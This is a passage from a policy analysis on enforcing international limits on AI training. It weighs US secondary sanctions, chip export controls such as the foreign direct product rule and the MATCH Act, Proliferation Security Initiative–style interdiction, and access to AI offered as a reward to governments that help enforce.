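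Suppose the bank earns 1 a year from Iranian business and 100 from business that needs dollars. Even a 2% chance of losing the dollar business is an expected loss of 2, so the bank drops its Iranian business whatever its government thinks. Banks also know that the United States punishes violations heavily. In 2014 BNP Paribas of France agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, in violation of the ordinary sanctions.

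A US law signed on 31 December 2011 threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they paid Iran's central bank for oil. A country could protect its banks for 180 days at a time by significantly reducing its purchases, and about twenty did so, including China, India, Japan and South Korea. From 2013 buyers also had to hold Iran's earnings in local accounts, which Iran could spend only on trade with the buyer's country. This gave Indian and Korean exporters a captive customer, which provided their countries some compensation for complying. The European Union did not need the threat and imposed its own ban on Iranian oil from July 2012.

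In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, and the oil sanctions returned that November. Eight buyers got temporary exemptions, which ended in May 2019. European governments opposed the policy, which makes it a cleaner test of coercion than the 2012 sanctions.

The third case is a December 2023 executive order that let the US Treasury penalise foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Within weeks, banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began delaying or refusing Russian payments.

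| Trade | Before the measure | After it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's crude oil exports, 2012 measures | About 2.5 million barrels a day (2011) | About 1.1 million (2013) | Recovered after the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Iran's crude oil exports, 2018 measures | About 2.5 million barrels a day (spring 2018) | Under 0.5 million (late 2019) | About 1.5 million (2024), nearly all to China |
| EU trade with Iran, 2018 measures | About €21 billion (2017) | About €5 billion (2019) | |
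| Chinese exports to Russia of the parts most useful for weapons | About $600 million (December 2023) | About $300 million a month (spring 2024) | |
| All Turkish exports to Russia | About $11 billion (2023) | About $8.5 billion (2024) | |

The fall in Iranian exports after 2018 shows that secondary sanctions can make companies comply with a policy their own governments reject. But the target may still not give in. Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement in 2013, when the sanctions hurt less. In 2019, under harsher sanctions, it began breaking the limits it had accepted, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The sanctions were probably not the main reason for the change, since Washington was offering a deal in 2013 and abandoned one in 2018.

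Sanctioned states can also trade through firms that the threat can't hurt. The Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the dollar system in 2012, but the bank kept handling Iranian payments because it had little left to lose. Much of Iran's oil now goes to small Chinese refineries that do almost no business in dollars and buy the oil at a discount. China's total exports to Russia still rose by about 4% in 2024, after rising 47% in 2023, as traders turned to regional banks and middlemen. A state breaking an AI limit would look for similar partners, perhaps a state bank with no foreign business that could finance a data centre.

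### Europe tries to refuse

The European Union has had a law against American secondary sanctions since 1996. Its *blocking statute* forbids European companies to comply with certain American measures and lets them sue for the damage those measures cause. In August 2018 the EU extended it to the sanctions on Iran that the United States had restored.

The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project that same month. It had already said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that American investors held more than 30% of its shares. Compared with that exposure, a fine from a sympathetic European government was a small risk. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a firm might be excused from the statute if obeying it would cause disproportionate losses.

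France, Germany and Britain also tried to avoid the dollar. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a clearing house meant to let firms trade with Iran without sending money across borders. A European firm selling medicine to Iran would be paid by a European firm buying Iranian goods, while the Iranian buyer paid the Iranian seller. This required trade in both directions, and few European firms dared to buy oil, Iran's main export. INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it three years later, blaming Iranian obstruction. Iran may well have been obstructive, but it also had little to gain from a channel that could not handle oil.

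Three rich European governments had a blocking law, a payment channel and a strong wish to keep trading with Iran, but they could not persuade their own companies to risk US sanctions. Their failure is encouraging for a coalition that has US support.

### How Washington controls a chip made in Taiwan

In its current form, the *foreign direct product rule* brings a foreign-made item under American export controls if American technology helped to make it. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, dates the rule to 1959. *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out separate versions for different products and destinations.

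Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan.

1. BIS first considers whether ordinary American rules apply. According to the law firm WSGR, these cover goods leaving the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign goods containing more than a minimal share of controlled American parts. TSMC's chip is none of these.
2. BIS then looks at how TSMC made the chip. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of listed American software or technology, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is. TSMC's factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American. One essential machine is enough, and BIS counts even testing equipment as essential, according to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*.
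3. The chip must also be powerful enough. The control list sets a threshold for computing performance, which Nvidia's H100 exceeds about three times over.
4. The destination must be one that the rule covers, such as China, or a company with its headquarters there.
5. If all of this holds, TSMC needs a licence from Washington to ship a Taiwanese product from Taiwan, and BIS will normally refuse.

If TSMC shipped a chip in violation of US export rules, it would risk fines and, worse, losing the parts and engineers that keep its American machines running. These risks would apply without any decision by Taiwan's government.

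Washington first used the rule this way against the Chinese company Huawei in May 2020, and only for chips that Huawei had helped to design. The rule did not cover a chip designed by American engineers and made in Taiwan, as ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* explains. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to any such chip meant for Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it sold its Honor phone brand. By 2024 revenue was back to 862 billion.

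Taiwan lost little from the embargo on Huawei. Huawei had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers took up the capacity and TSMC's sales kept growing. An embargo is much easier to impose on a supplier when other customers are waiting to buy.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The controls of October 2022 applied the same approach to China as a whole. They covered advanced chips, design software and chipmaking machines, and cut off indirect access through foreign manufacturers, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. Washington did not yet apply the direct product rule to most Dutch and Japanese machines. It negotiated instead, and for some months ASML and Tokyo Electron could sell China machines that their American competitors could not.

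The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for its more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The United States had given up sales first, and Applied Materials and Lam Research each warned of losing up to about $2.5 billion in a year. Lisa Martin recommends this kind of visible sacrifice to a state recruiting others. Washington could also have imposed the direct product rule if the talks failed, and the Japanese and Dutch governments had security concerns of their own. Because the talks were secret, outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors mattered.

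Joining also cost the Netherlands less than expected. ASML's sales in China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, because Chinese factories bought machines the rules did not cover and stocked up on those they expected to lose access to. The 2023 agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the Netherlands would accept a large loss.

### Exemptions, caps and a 150-day deadline

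In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking machines built almost anywhere. Faegre Drinker (2024), a law firm, explains that the new rule can cover a foreign machine if it contains a chip made with a tool derived from American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. But BIS exempted equipment from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that had adequate controls or were likely to adopt them. South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia got no exemption.

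Exempting countries that write their own export controls is a cleverer design than simply threatening them. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists these exemptions among the incentives for other countries. A country that writes its own controls keeps its licensing decisions at home, which a government that cares about sovereignty will value. An AI coalition could offer the same incentive by exempting supplier countries once their own rules met an agreed standard.

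In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which aimed to stop chips reaching China through third countries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, while China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced limits on how many they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, saying it insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status.

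In November 2026, BIS issued a new rule that covers chips Chinese firms rent abroad and also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose parent company is American, provided that the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Washington may simply trust its own companies more, but Malaysia could understandably see the exclusion as a commercial advantage presented as a security measure.

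The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by giving allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they could not show progress, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls through the direct product rule, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that companies that defied the rule could face fines, the loss of American technology, and perhaps the seizure of assets. It adds that the Senate version puts more weight on positive incentives.

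*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had softened the bill's terms, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with Washington's permission.

The US MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided 27% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The Dutch Prime Minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)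 reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". People's Daily Online and Xinhua are Chinese state media and have good reason to publicize disputes among China's rivals, but this dispute is real. The Dutch foreign ministry had already called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

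The objection is legal as well as financial. According to CSIS, the Netherlands and Japan would both need to pass demanding new legislation to join a joint regime for DUV machines, so even a willing government might miss the deadline. It would then be wrongly counted as a free-rider.

### China copies the method

In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended its blacklists to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one. American pressure connected with the rule helped prompt the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the shortage of its simple chips shut down Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS, although neither Honda nor Mexico had any part in the dispute.

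In October 2025 China announced controls of its own that reached abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, so almost no maker of advanced electronics could be sure the rule would not apply to it.

Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both rules for a year. When the year ran out in November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. On the same day, China extended its own pause by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China still requires export licences for seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, including two used in high-performance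 magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

Washington traded away an enforcement measure to protect its supply of magnets. If it used the same tools to enforce an AI limit, China could bargain over that limit in the next trade dispute.

### Who ends up paying?

Suppose a supplier country would lose 6 in trade by joining an embargo, while its own participation would make it safer by only 2, so it stays out. A leading state can bring it in by paying it slightly more than 4 or by threatening a penalty of slightly more than 4. The trade is lost either way, but the payment shifts most of that loss to the leader, while the threat leaves all of it with the supplier.

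Coercion does stop free-riding in the narrow sense that the embargo gets the supplier it needs. But it places the burden on whichever country depends most on American money or machines, rather than sharing it according to who gains. That country might have done its share willingly if asked.

Threats also weaken over time because, unlike payments, they give the supplier a reason to escape. If the threatened penalty is worth 8 today and the supplier reduces its dependence by a fifth each year, the penalty falls to 3.3 after four years, less than the 4 needed to keep the supplier in. Huawei's recovery suggests that a well-funded target can find substitutes in about that time. Similarly, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects lost sales to push Chinese rivals into building their own tools faster. He has a stake in those sales, but China was building the tools anyway.

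The dollar's dominance is declining much more slowly. Its share of central banks' reserves has fallen from about two-thirds in 2015 to somewhat under 60%, and Russian officials say that trade with China is now almost entirely in roubles and yuan. Yet the dollar was still on one side of nearly nine in ten currency trades in 2025. For an AI limit that has to hold for a decade or so, the threat of financial sanctions looks more durable than the threat of technology controls.

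Carrying out a threat against a free-rider can hurt the state that made it, so coercion works best on the firms an embargo needs least. Washington could cut a small bank off from the dollar with little harm to itself. Cutting ASML off from American parts would deprive Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona factories of machines they need. Dutch ministers know this, which is probably why they feel able to call the bill unacceptable in public.

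The legal basis is also questionable. *Out of Control* finds that the expanding rule is increasingly in tension with international and American law, but that companies are unlikely to challenge it successfully. A treaty would remove most of this difficulty because members would have consented in advance to the penalties, but it would not help against non-members.

### When the United States breaks the limit

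Everything so far assumes that Washington wants the limit enforced. If an American company were training the forbidden model with the government's approval, nobody could threaten its banks with losing access to dollars. The United States could also sanction a Dutch or Korean firm that joined an embargo against it. Since the 1970s, American law has penalised companies under its jurisdiction for taking part in foreign boycotts that Washington opposes.

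Other countries could write rules of their own. If the Netherlands copied the American test and applied it to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, it could claim control over nearly every leading AI chip, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia. The machines need regular servicing, so ASML would have some control even over those it has already sold. But their light sources come from a plant in San Diego, and the Dutch rely on American protection. If the two governments' rules conflicted, Taiwan would very likely follow the American ones.

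China's position is stronger. Its rare-earth rule is the only foreign control of this kind that has got Washington to suspend a US control, and it did so in three weeks. If the United States defected, China would therefore be the country most likely to enforce AI limits against it, although China would also be protecting its own AI industry, and few US allies would want to help. China's leverage may also weaken as the United States and its partners open new mines and refineries. Even a complete cut-off would affect the United States slowly, because it already has most of the world's AI chips, and magnets and metals matter for building new data centres but hardly at all for running existing ones.

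## What can a voluntary interdiction coalition do?

Washington can threaten foreign banks and factories to make them enforce its rules, or it can ask other governments to volunteer. The largest voluntary arrangement of this kind is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in Kraków, Poland, on 31 May 2003. Governments that join pledge to *interdict*, or stop in transit, shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that deliver them, and the goods needed to make them. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and a member that does nothing faces no penalty.

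The Proliferation Security Initiative grew out of an embarrassing episode in December 2002. At American request, the Spanish navy boarded the So San, a North Korean freighter flying no flag, and found 15 Scud missiles under bags of cement. North Korea had sold them legally to Yemen and no law allowed anyone to keep them, so the ship went on to deliver them. Dunne (2013), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, points out that the initiative did not close this gap, because its members can use only the powers they already have. Dunne used to run counter-proliferation policy at British customs, and the account is mostly about what customs officers can and can't do.

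### How an interdiction works

In September 2003 the 11 founding countries, the United States and ten of its allies, agreed on a short Statement of Interdiction Principles. Any country can join by publicly endorsing it. Endorsers promise to exchange information quickly and to strengthen their laws. *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003), a State Department leaflet, lists more specific promises, such as consenting "under the appropriate circumstances" to other countries boarding their ships, searching suspect ships in their own waters, and making suspect aircraft land.

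Suppose British intelligence learns that a container of centrifuge parts will pass through Singapore on its way to a secret weapons programme.

1. Britain tells Singapore which ship and which container to look for.
2. Singapore's officials decide whether the suspicion is reasonable. The initiative has no common standard, and some countries act only on evidence of an actual offence.
3. If the container is changing ships, customs officers may have days to find it on the quay. If it is staying on board, they have much less time, and in many countries they can take it only if it breaches UN sanctions.
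4. The officers open the container. If the goods are illegal they seize them, or send them back to the exporting country, which usually has the best chance of prosecuting someone.

A ship that will not call at a friendly port is much harder to stop. On the high seas, only the *flag state*, the country that registered the ship, can normally authorise a boarding. Britain would ask the flag state for permission while also asking the ship's operator to change course. The operator's consent is usually more useful, because a boarding party can hardly open a container in the middle of a stack at sea. Dunne calls interdictions in international waters extremely rare. The vast majority of interdictions involve containers in port that hold *dual-use goods*, which have both civilian and military uses.

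The United States has made boarding easier by signing agreements with 11 flag states. They include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. If Liberia does not answer an American request within two hours, the United States may board, so a flag state can't block an interdiction by ignoring the request.

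Governments have more power over aircraft, because they control their own airspace. In March 2011 Turkey let an Iranian cargo plane bound for Syria cross its territory only if it landed at Diyarbakir, where officials found small arms, ammunition and mortar shells. The inspection was not an operation under the initiative, because the weapons were conventional, but it used the same method.

### The BBC China and the missing statistics

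The best-known success came in October 2003, when the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy stopped a shipment of centrifuge equipment to Libya from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The equipment was aboard the BBC China, a ship registered in Antigua and Barbuda. Its German owners agreed to divert it to an Italian port, where officials unloaded the equipment. Two months later Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, although it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since the spring.

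American officials presented the seizure as a success for the initiative, and later accounts contradicted them. The dispute is partly about labels, because all four governments were founders. But their intelligence services and customs officers could have worked together without the initiative, and there is little public evidence that the initiative led any of the governments to take a step it would otherwise have refused.

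Counting other cases cannot settle the matter. According to Dunne, the initiative has no official test of what counts as one of its interdictions, and countries were already doing much of this work before 2003. Officials also keep most seizures quiet to protect their sources. In 2005 the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, credited the United States and its partners with 11 successful efforts in nine months but gave few details. Members have since become reluctant to publish any figure except the number of endorsers.

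Countries also cooperate on interdiction without endorsing the coalition. The United States, for example, has raised North Korean flights to Iran with China, whose airspace they crossed. Comparing members with non-members would therefore understate what ordinary diplomacy can do.

### Who joins and who turns up

The number of endorsers rose quickly, from 11 to 102 by April 2013, and then slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* lists 105 countries and the Holy See as of June 2018, and by 2025 the total was 116. Some recent growth has come from Africa, where Guinea-Bissau became the 14th endorser in 2024, allAfrica reports.

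Fewer countries take part in the work of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). The Arms Control Association's *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* reports that 70 attended the anniversary meeting in May 2023. In April 2025 France hosted representatives of 14 states at Toulon, where French forces practised boarding a suspect ship, according to the PSI's *2025 PSI Golden Isles exercise held in France* (2025). Experts from 26 countries went to an exercise in Tokyo that December, but only Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States sent forces for the live part at sea.

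The host usually organises the exercise, and in the Asia-Pacific six countries take turns. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *APER Joint Statement* (2025) lists 11 exercises there since 2014, two each hosted by Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and one by New Zealand. New Zealand hosted its second in Auckland in November 2026, so it has now hosted as many as the United States, whose economy is more than a hundred times larger. Its navy also recently spent three months helping to enforce the UN sanctions on North Korea, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*. This is the opposite of what the exploitation hypothesis predicts, though an exercise costs far less than a war and the host can keep it small.

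The exercises have also become more realistic. In 2012 the US Navy led three of the four live exercises, and some members complained that boarding ships at sea diverted attention from ports. The Tokyo exercise included a port drill run by the coast guard, customs and police. Maritime NZ's *Keeping our ports secure* (2026) describes the Auckland exercise, where New Zealand's maritime regulator led the port part with customs officers, the defence force and the port company.

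China, India, Indonesia and Brazil do not appear on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List*. China has long questioned whether the initiative's interdictions are legal. Its absence matters most because so much of the world's cargo passes through its ports. A shipment from North Korea to Iran can travel through China without reaching a member's customs officers.

### A free pledge and an expensive seizure

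Joining the Proliferation Security Initiative requires no ratification, ships or new laws. Governments promise only what they are "able and willing" to do, and may get training in return. These terms suit countries that want to help but fear a commitment they can't meet, and largely explain how the initiative reached more than 100 members.

But a pledge that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence of what a government will do. Russia endorsed the initiative in 2004, and in 2013 Dunne still listed Russia among the 21 states that steer it. In early 2024 Russia was firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine, although the initiative exists partly to stop North Korea from exporting such missiles.

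Even a willing government may hesitate to seize cargo, because it often bears the loss if the seizure was a mistake. In several member states, the customs service is liable for the costs if the goods turn out to be legal. Dunne reports that this has made officials reluctant to look for suspect cargo. The country that sent the warning does not bear this risk, and every other member benefits if the warning is right.

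Suppose a port country gains 3 by stopping a real shipment and pays 5 in compensation for stopping an innocent one. If a warning has a 60% chance of being right, acting on it has an expected gain of 1.8 and an expected cost of 2, so the port country lets the shipment through. If the country that sent the warning agreed to pay half of any compensation, the port country's expected cost would fall to 1 and it would act. The warning country would also have a reason to check its intelligence more carefully. A coalition enforcing an AI limit could easily adopt this rule, and doing so would probably achieve more than gaining another hundred endorsements.

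### Could customs officers stop AI chips?

AI servers are heavy enough to need a freight forwarder. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging, so the servers for a 100,000-chip training run would weigh about 2,100 tonnes and fill about 16 large cargo planes. But the servers for 1,000 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's training cap in about a month, would weigh only 21 tonnes and fit in a few shipping containers. Smugglers can split such a shipment among several routes and avoid ports known for inspections. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are far easier to control, since each fills dozens of containers and the only manufacturer knows every buyer.

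AI chips are so valuable that they often travel by air, where ship-boarding agreements with Panama or Liberia don't help. Intercepting air shipments depends on whether countries along the route will inspect planes at their airports or refuse them passage. A direct flight from Taipei to Shanghai need not cross any third country, so if Taiwan stopped enforcing the limit, its partners would have almost no chance to intercept the chips.

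The larger difficulty is that nearly all the trade is legal. Centrifuge parts have few legitimate buyers, while hospitals, banks and universities all buy AI servers. Suppose one in 200 server shipments through an airport is illegal, and screening flags 90% of the illegal shipments and 5% of the legal ones. Out of 10,000 shipments, officers would stop 45 illegal ones and about 500 legal ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that fast-growing demand already makes chip controls hard to enforce. More demand would also mean more legal cargo to search.

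A treaty that required records of every chip from the factory onwards, as Scher and colleagues propose, would greatly help an interdiction coalition. Customs officers could compare a server's serial numbers with its registered destination, and a mismatch would justify opening the rest of the shipment.

Officers would also need legal authority to seize what they find. A container of Nvidia servers on its way to a banned buyer may break American rules without breaking those of the port it is passing through. Customs officers there would then have no authority to seize it, just as the Spanish navy had none to seize the missiles it found on the So San. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to control goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No such resolution covers AI chips, and both Washington and Beijing could veto one. Countries can still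 legislate on their own. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips. Singapore and Thailand have both endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, so they already have officials who handle interdiction requests, and a similar law would let those officials act on chips.

Interdiction can't stop a finished model from crossing a border, because its weights can be sent over the internet. A terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours to send on a one-gigabit office connection. The initiative's members named "intangible technology transfers" as a new problem at their 2023 meeting and took it up in their Tokyo exercise, but customs searches are of little use against a file sent online. Rented computing doesn't cross a border as cargo either. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* discusses American bills, including the Remote Access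 Security Act, that would extend controls to rented computing.

### Proposals for AI

Published plans for AI mostly try to control chip sales and don't address shipments in transit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of restricted countries, with an international authority issuing the licences, but doubts that this arrangement could withstand a member that later decided to break it. Interdiction could partly make up for that weakness if that member's exports had to pass through other members' ports.

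*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building the checks into the chip, so that a buyer outside the agreement could prove it was using the chip as promised. If the mechanism resisted tampering, it would still work on smuggled chips. A simpler idea is to make chips report their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require this, and says no hardware changes are needed. Location reports would be useful to an interdiction coalition because only countries with good intelligence services can now supply the warnings that lead to seizures.

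An interdiction coalition for AI would need far fewer members than the Proliferation Security Initiative has. The chipmaking countries and a dozen or so transit hubs would cover most routes, so the coalition could ask more of each member. A government might have to pass a law allowing seizures, pay into a fund to compensate for mistaken ones, and publish how many shipments it inspects each year. Some governments would refuse, and the others would then know to watch their ports. The coalition could keep chips from a smaller defector for a time, but it could do little about China's large existing stock.

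## Can access to advanced AI be made conditional on helping to enforce?

Governments that join the Proliferation Security Initiative get some training and little else. A coalition that controlled the best AI could offer far more. It could reserve chip sales, rented computing power and access to its strongest models for governments that help enforce the limit.

### Paying for a public good with a private one

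The economist Mancur Olson explained how such offers work in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A lobby that raises crop prices helps every farmer, including those who never paid dues, yet the American Farm Bureau had more than a million member families. Olson noticed that members could buy insurance and supplies on good terms through the bureau's affiliates. Farmers paid dues to get these benefits, and the dues also funded the lobbying. Olson called these benefits *selective incentives* because only those who contribute to the shared cause receive them.

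Access to AI is a suitable reward for helping to enforce limits because it is a *club good*, a shared benefit that can be withheld from non-members. Portugal is safer when a dangerous project ends, even if Portugal did nothing to stop it, but it can't use a model if the company running the model closes Portuguese accounts.

The economist George Stigler later pointed out a weakness in Olson's mechanism. The Farm Bureau has to recover the cost of lobbying from its members, so an ordinary insurer without that cost can sell the same policy for less. A selective incentive therefore works only if people can't get the same thing elsewhere without helping.

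### When a government joins, and when it signs and shirks

Suppose a government would gain 10 a year from access to the coalition's AI, and joining sanctions on a defector would cost it 4 a year in lost trade. Its trade is too small to decide whether the sanctions succeed, so safety doesn't affect its choice. The table shows what it would end up with each year.

| Terms of access | Joins and complies | Signs and shirks | Stays out |
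|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Members only, and nobody checks | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Members only; 30% chance that a shirker loses all access | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Members only; 60% chance that a shirker loses all access | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Members only; 60% chance that a shirker loses half its access | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Members only; 60% chance that a shirker loses all access, but a rival offers everyone AI worth 7 | 6 | 8.2 | 7 |

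Restricting access to members is enough to make the government sign, but not to make it help. It complies only if the expected penalty for shirking is more than the 4 it saves. The chance of being penalized has to be above 40% if a shirker loses all its access, and above 80% if it loses half. If the penalty is less than 40% of its access, the government will shirk even when it is certain to be caught.

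A suspension must also last long enough to make cheating worse than complying. A government that shirks for two years before anyone notices has gained 20. If the coalition then suspends it for one year, its average over the three years is 6.7 a year, which is better than complying. A two-year suspension would bring the average down to 5. With these figures, a suspension has to last more than two-thirds as long as the cheating went unnoticed. American prosecutors brought the Super Micro case ten months after the alleged shipments, and a similar delay would call for a suspension of at least seven months. A suspension that long would deter the next government, but it would not recover chips that had already reached the defector.

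Offering access also won't get a government to help if the access is worth less than the government would lose by helping. In the opening example, a government acting alone would have to pay 30 to end a project that threatened it, and would gain only 10. AI access worth another 10 would raise the gain to 20, so the government still would not act.

### Ozone, carbon and reactors

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful treaty to restrict trade with non-members. Its members had to stop buying ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. Scott Barrett argues that these limits made staying out more expensive as membership grew. Suppose staying out saves a country 4 units but costs it 0.1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. Any country in that position does better by joining once there are more than 40 members. The treaty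 therefore took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. By 2009 every UN member had ratified, so governments hardly ever had to apply the trade limits.

The threat was credible because members' own chemical companies gained when a non-member's products disappeared from the market. An AI club's threat would be less credible, because Nvidia or an American cloud company would lose a customer with every government the club suspended.

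*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calculated how large a penalty has to be to get countries to join an agreement on cutting emissions. In its model, each of 15 world regions chose whether to join a club whose members set the same minimum carbon price and charged a single tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no club with serious emission cuts held together. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough for full participation. At $50, near-full participation required a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest tested, attracted few regions.

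Nordhaus's result suggests that the offer of access to advanced AI could probably persuade states to carry out customs checks and impose modest sanctions, but would probably not be enough to make them join a trade war with a superpower. The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. A superpower that had decided to break an AI limit would be unlikely to obey such a law.

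The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) is the precedent closest in subject to an AI limit. Countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) reports that about 40 countries could build a bomb but only nine have. It attributes some of this restraint to civilian help, for example in Egypt, but notes that American protection of its allies also mattered.

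But the treaty rewards countries for forgoing nuclear weapons and offers nothing extra for stopping others from getting them. Japan's right to civilian nuclear help never depended on whether it joined sanctions against Iran. Enforcement fell to a few governments, mainly the United States, Israel and three European powers, which had their own reasons to act. An AI agreement that copied the nuclear bargain would probably get many compliant members and the same small group of enforcers.

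The nuclear club has also made exceptions. India never signed the treaty and tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell it civilian technology anyway, under pressure from the United States, which wanted India as a partner. A large country that stays out of an AI club could reasonably expect a similar offer.

### Why sharing technology can work better than paying cash

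Stafford and Trager ask when the leader in a technology race can persuade a laggard to drop out. In their model, two countries accumulate knowledge at an unpredictable pace, and some discoveries turn out to harm both. Whichever country builds transformative AI first gains a great deal at the other's expense.

If the leader offers yearly payments in return for restraint, the laggard will refuse, because it foresees that the leader will have no reason to keep paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries avoids both problems. It keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive even when neither side can fully monitor the other.

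But a deal depends on how far apart the two countries are. When the rewards for winning are high, a laggard that is too far behind can't force the leader to make one, and a laggard that is nearly level would presumably rather race.

Ukraine shows what can happen to a country that gives up its leverage. In 1994 it agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel and assurances about its borders. Its leverage was limited because it never had the codes to launch the weapons, but it had none left when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

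Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which a rival holds back its AI project in return for benefits and can resume the project if the benefits stop. Most of the governments an enforcement coalition needs have no AI project to resume. Their equivalent threat is to start trading with the defector again, which works only while the defector needs their goods. A small country should therefore insist on receiving benefits while it is enforcing, because its partners may not keep promises to provide them afterwards.

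### Two plans for an AI club

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, outlined an AI club in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear aid. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate export controls and other measures to keep non-members from undermining these efforts. Members would have to do more than under the nuclear bargain, because they would have to help with at least one kind of enforcement. The outline leaves open what would happen to a member that took the benefits but let its traders supply a defector.

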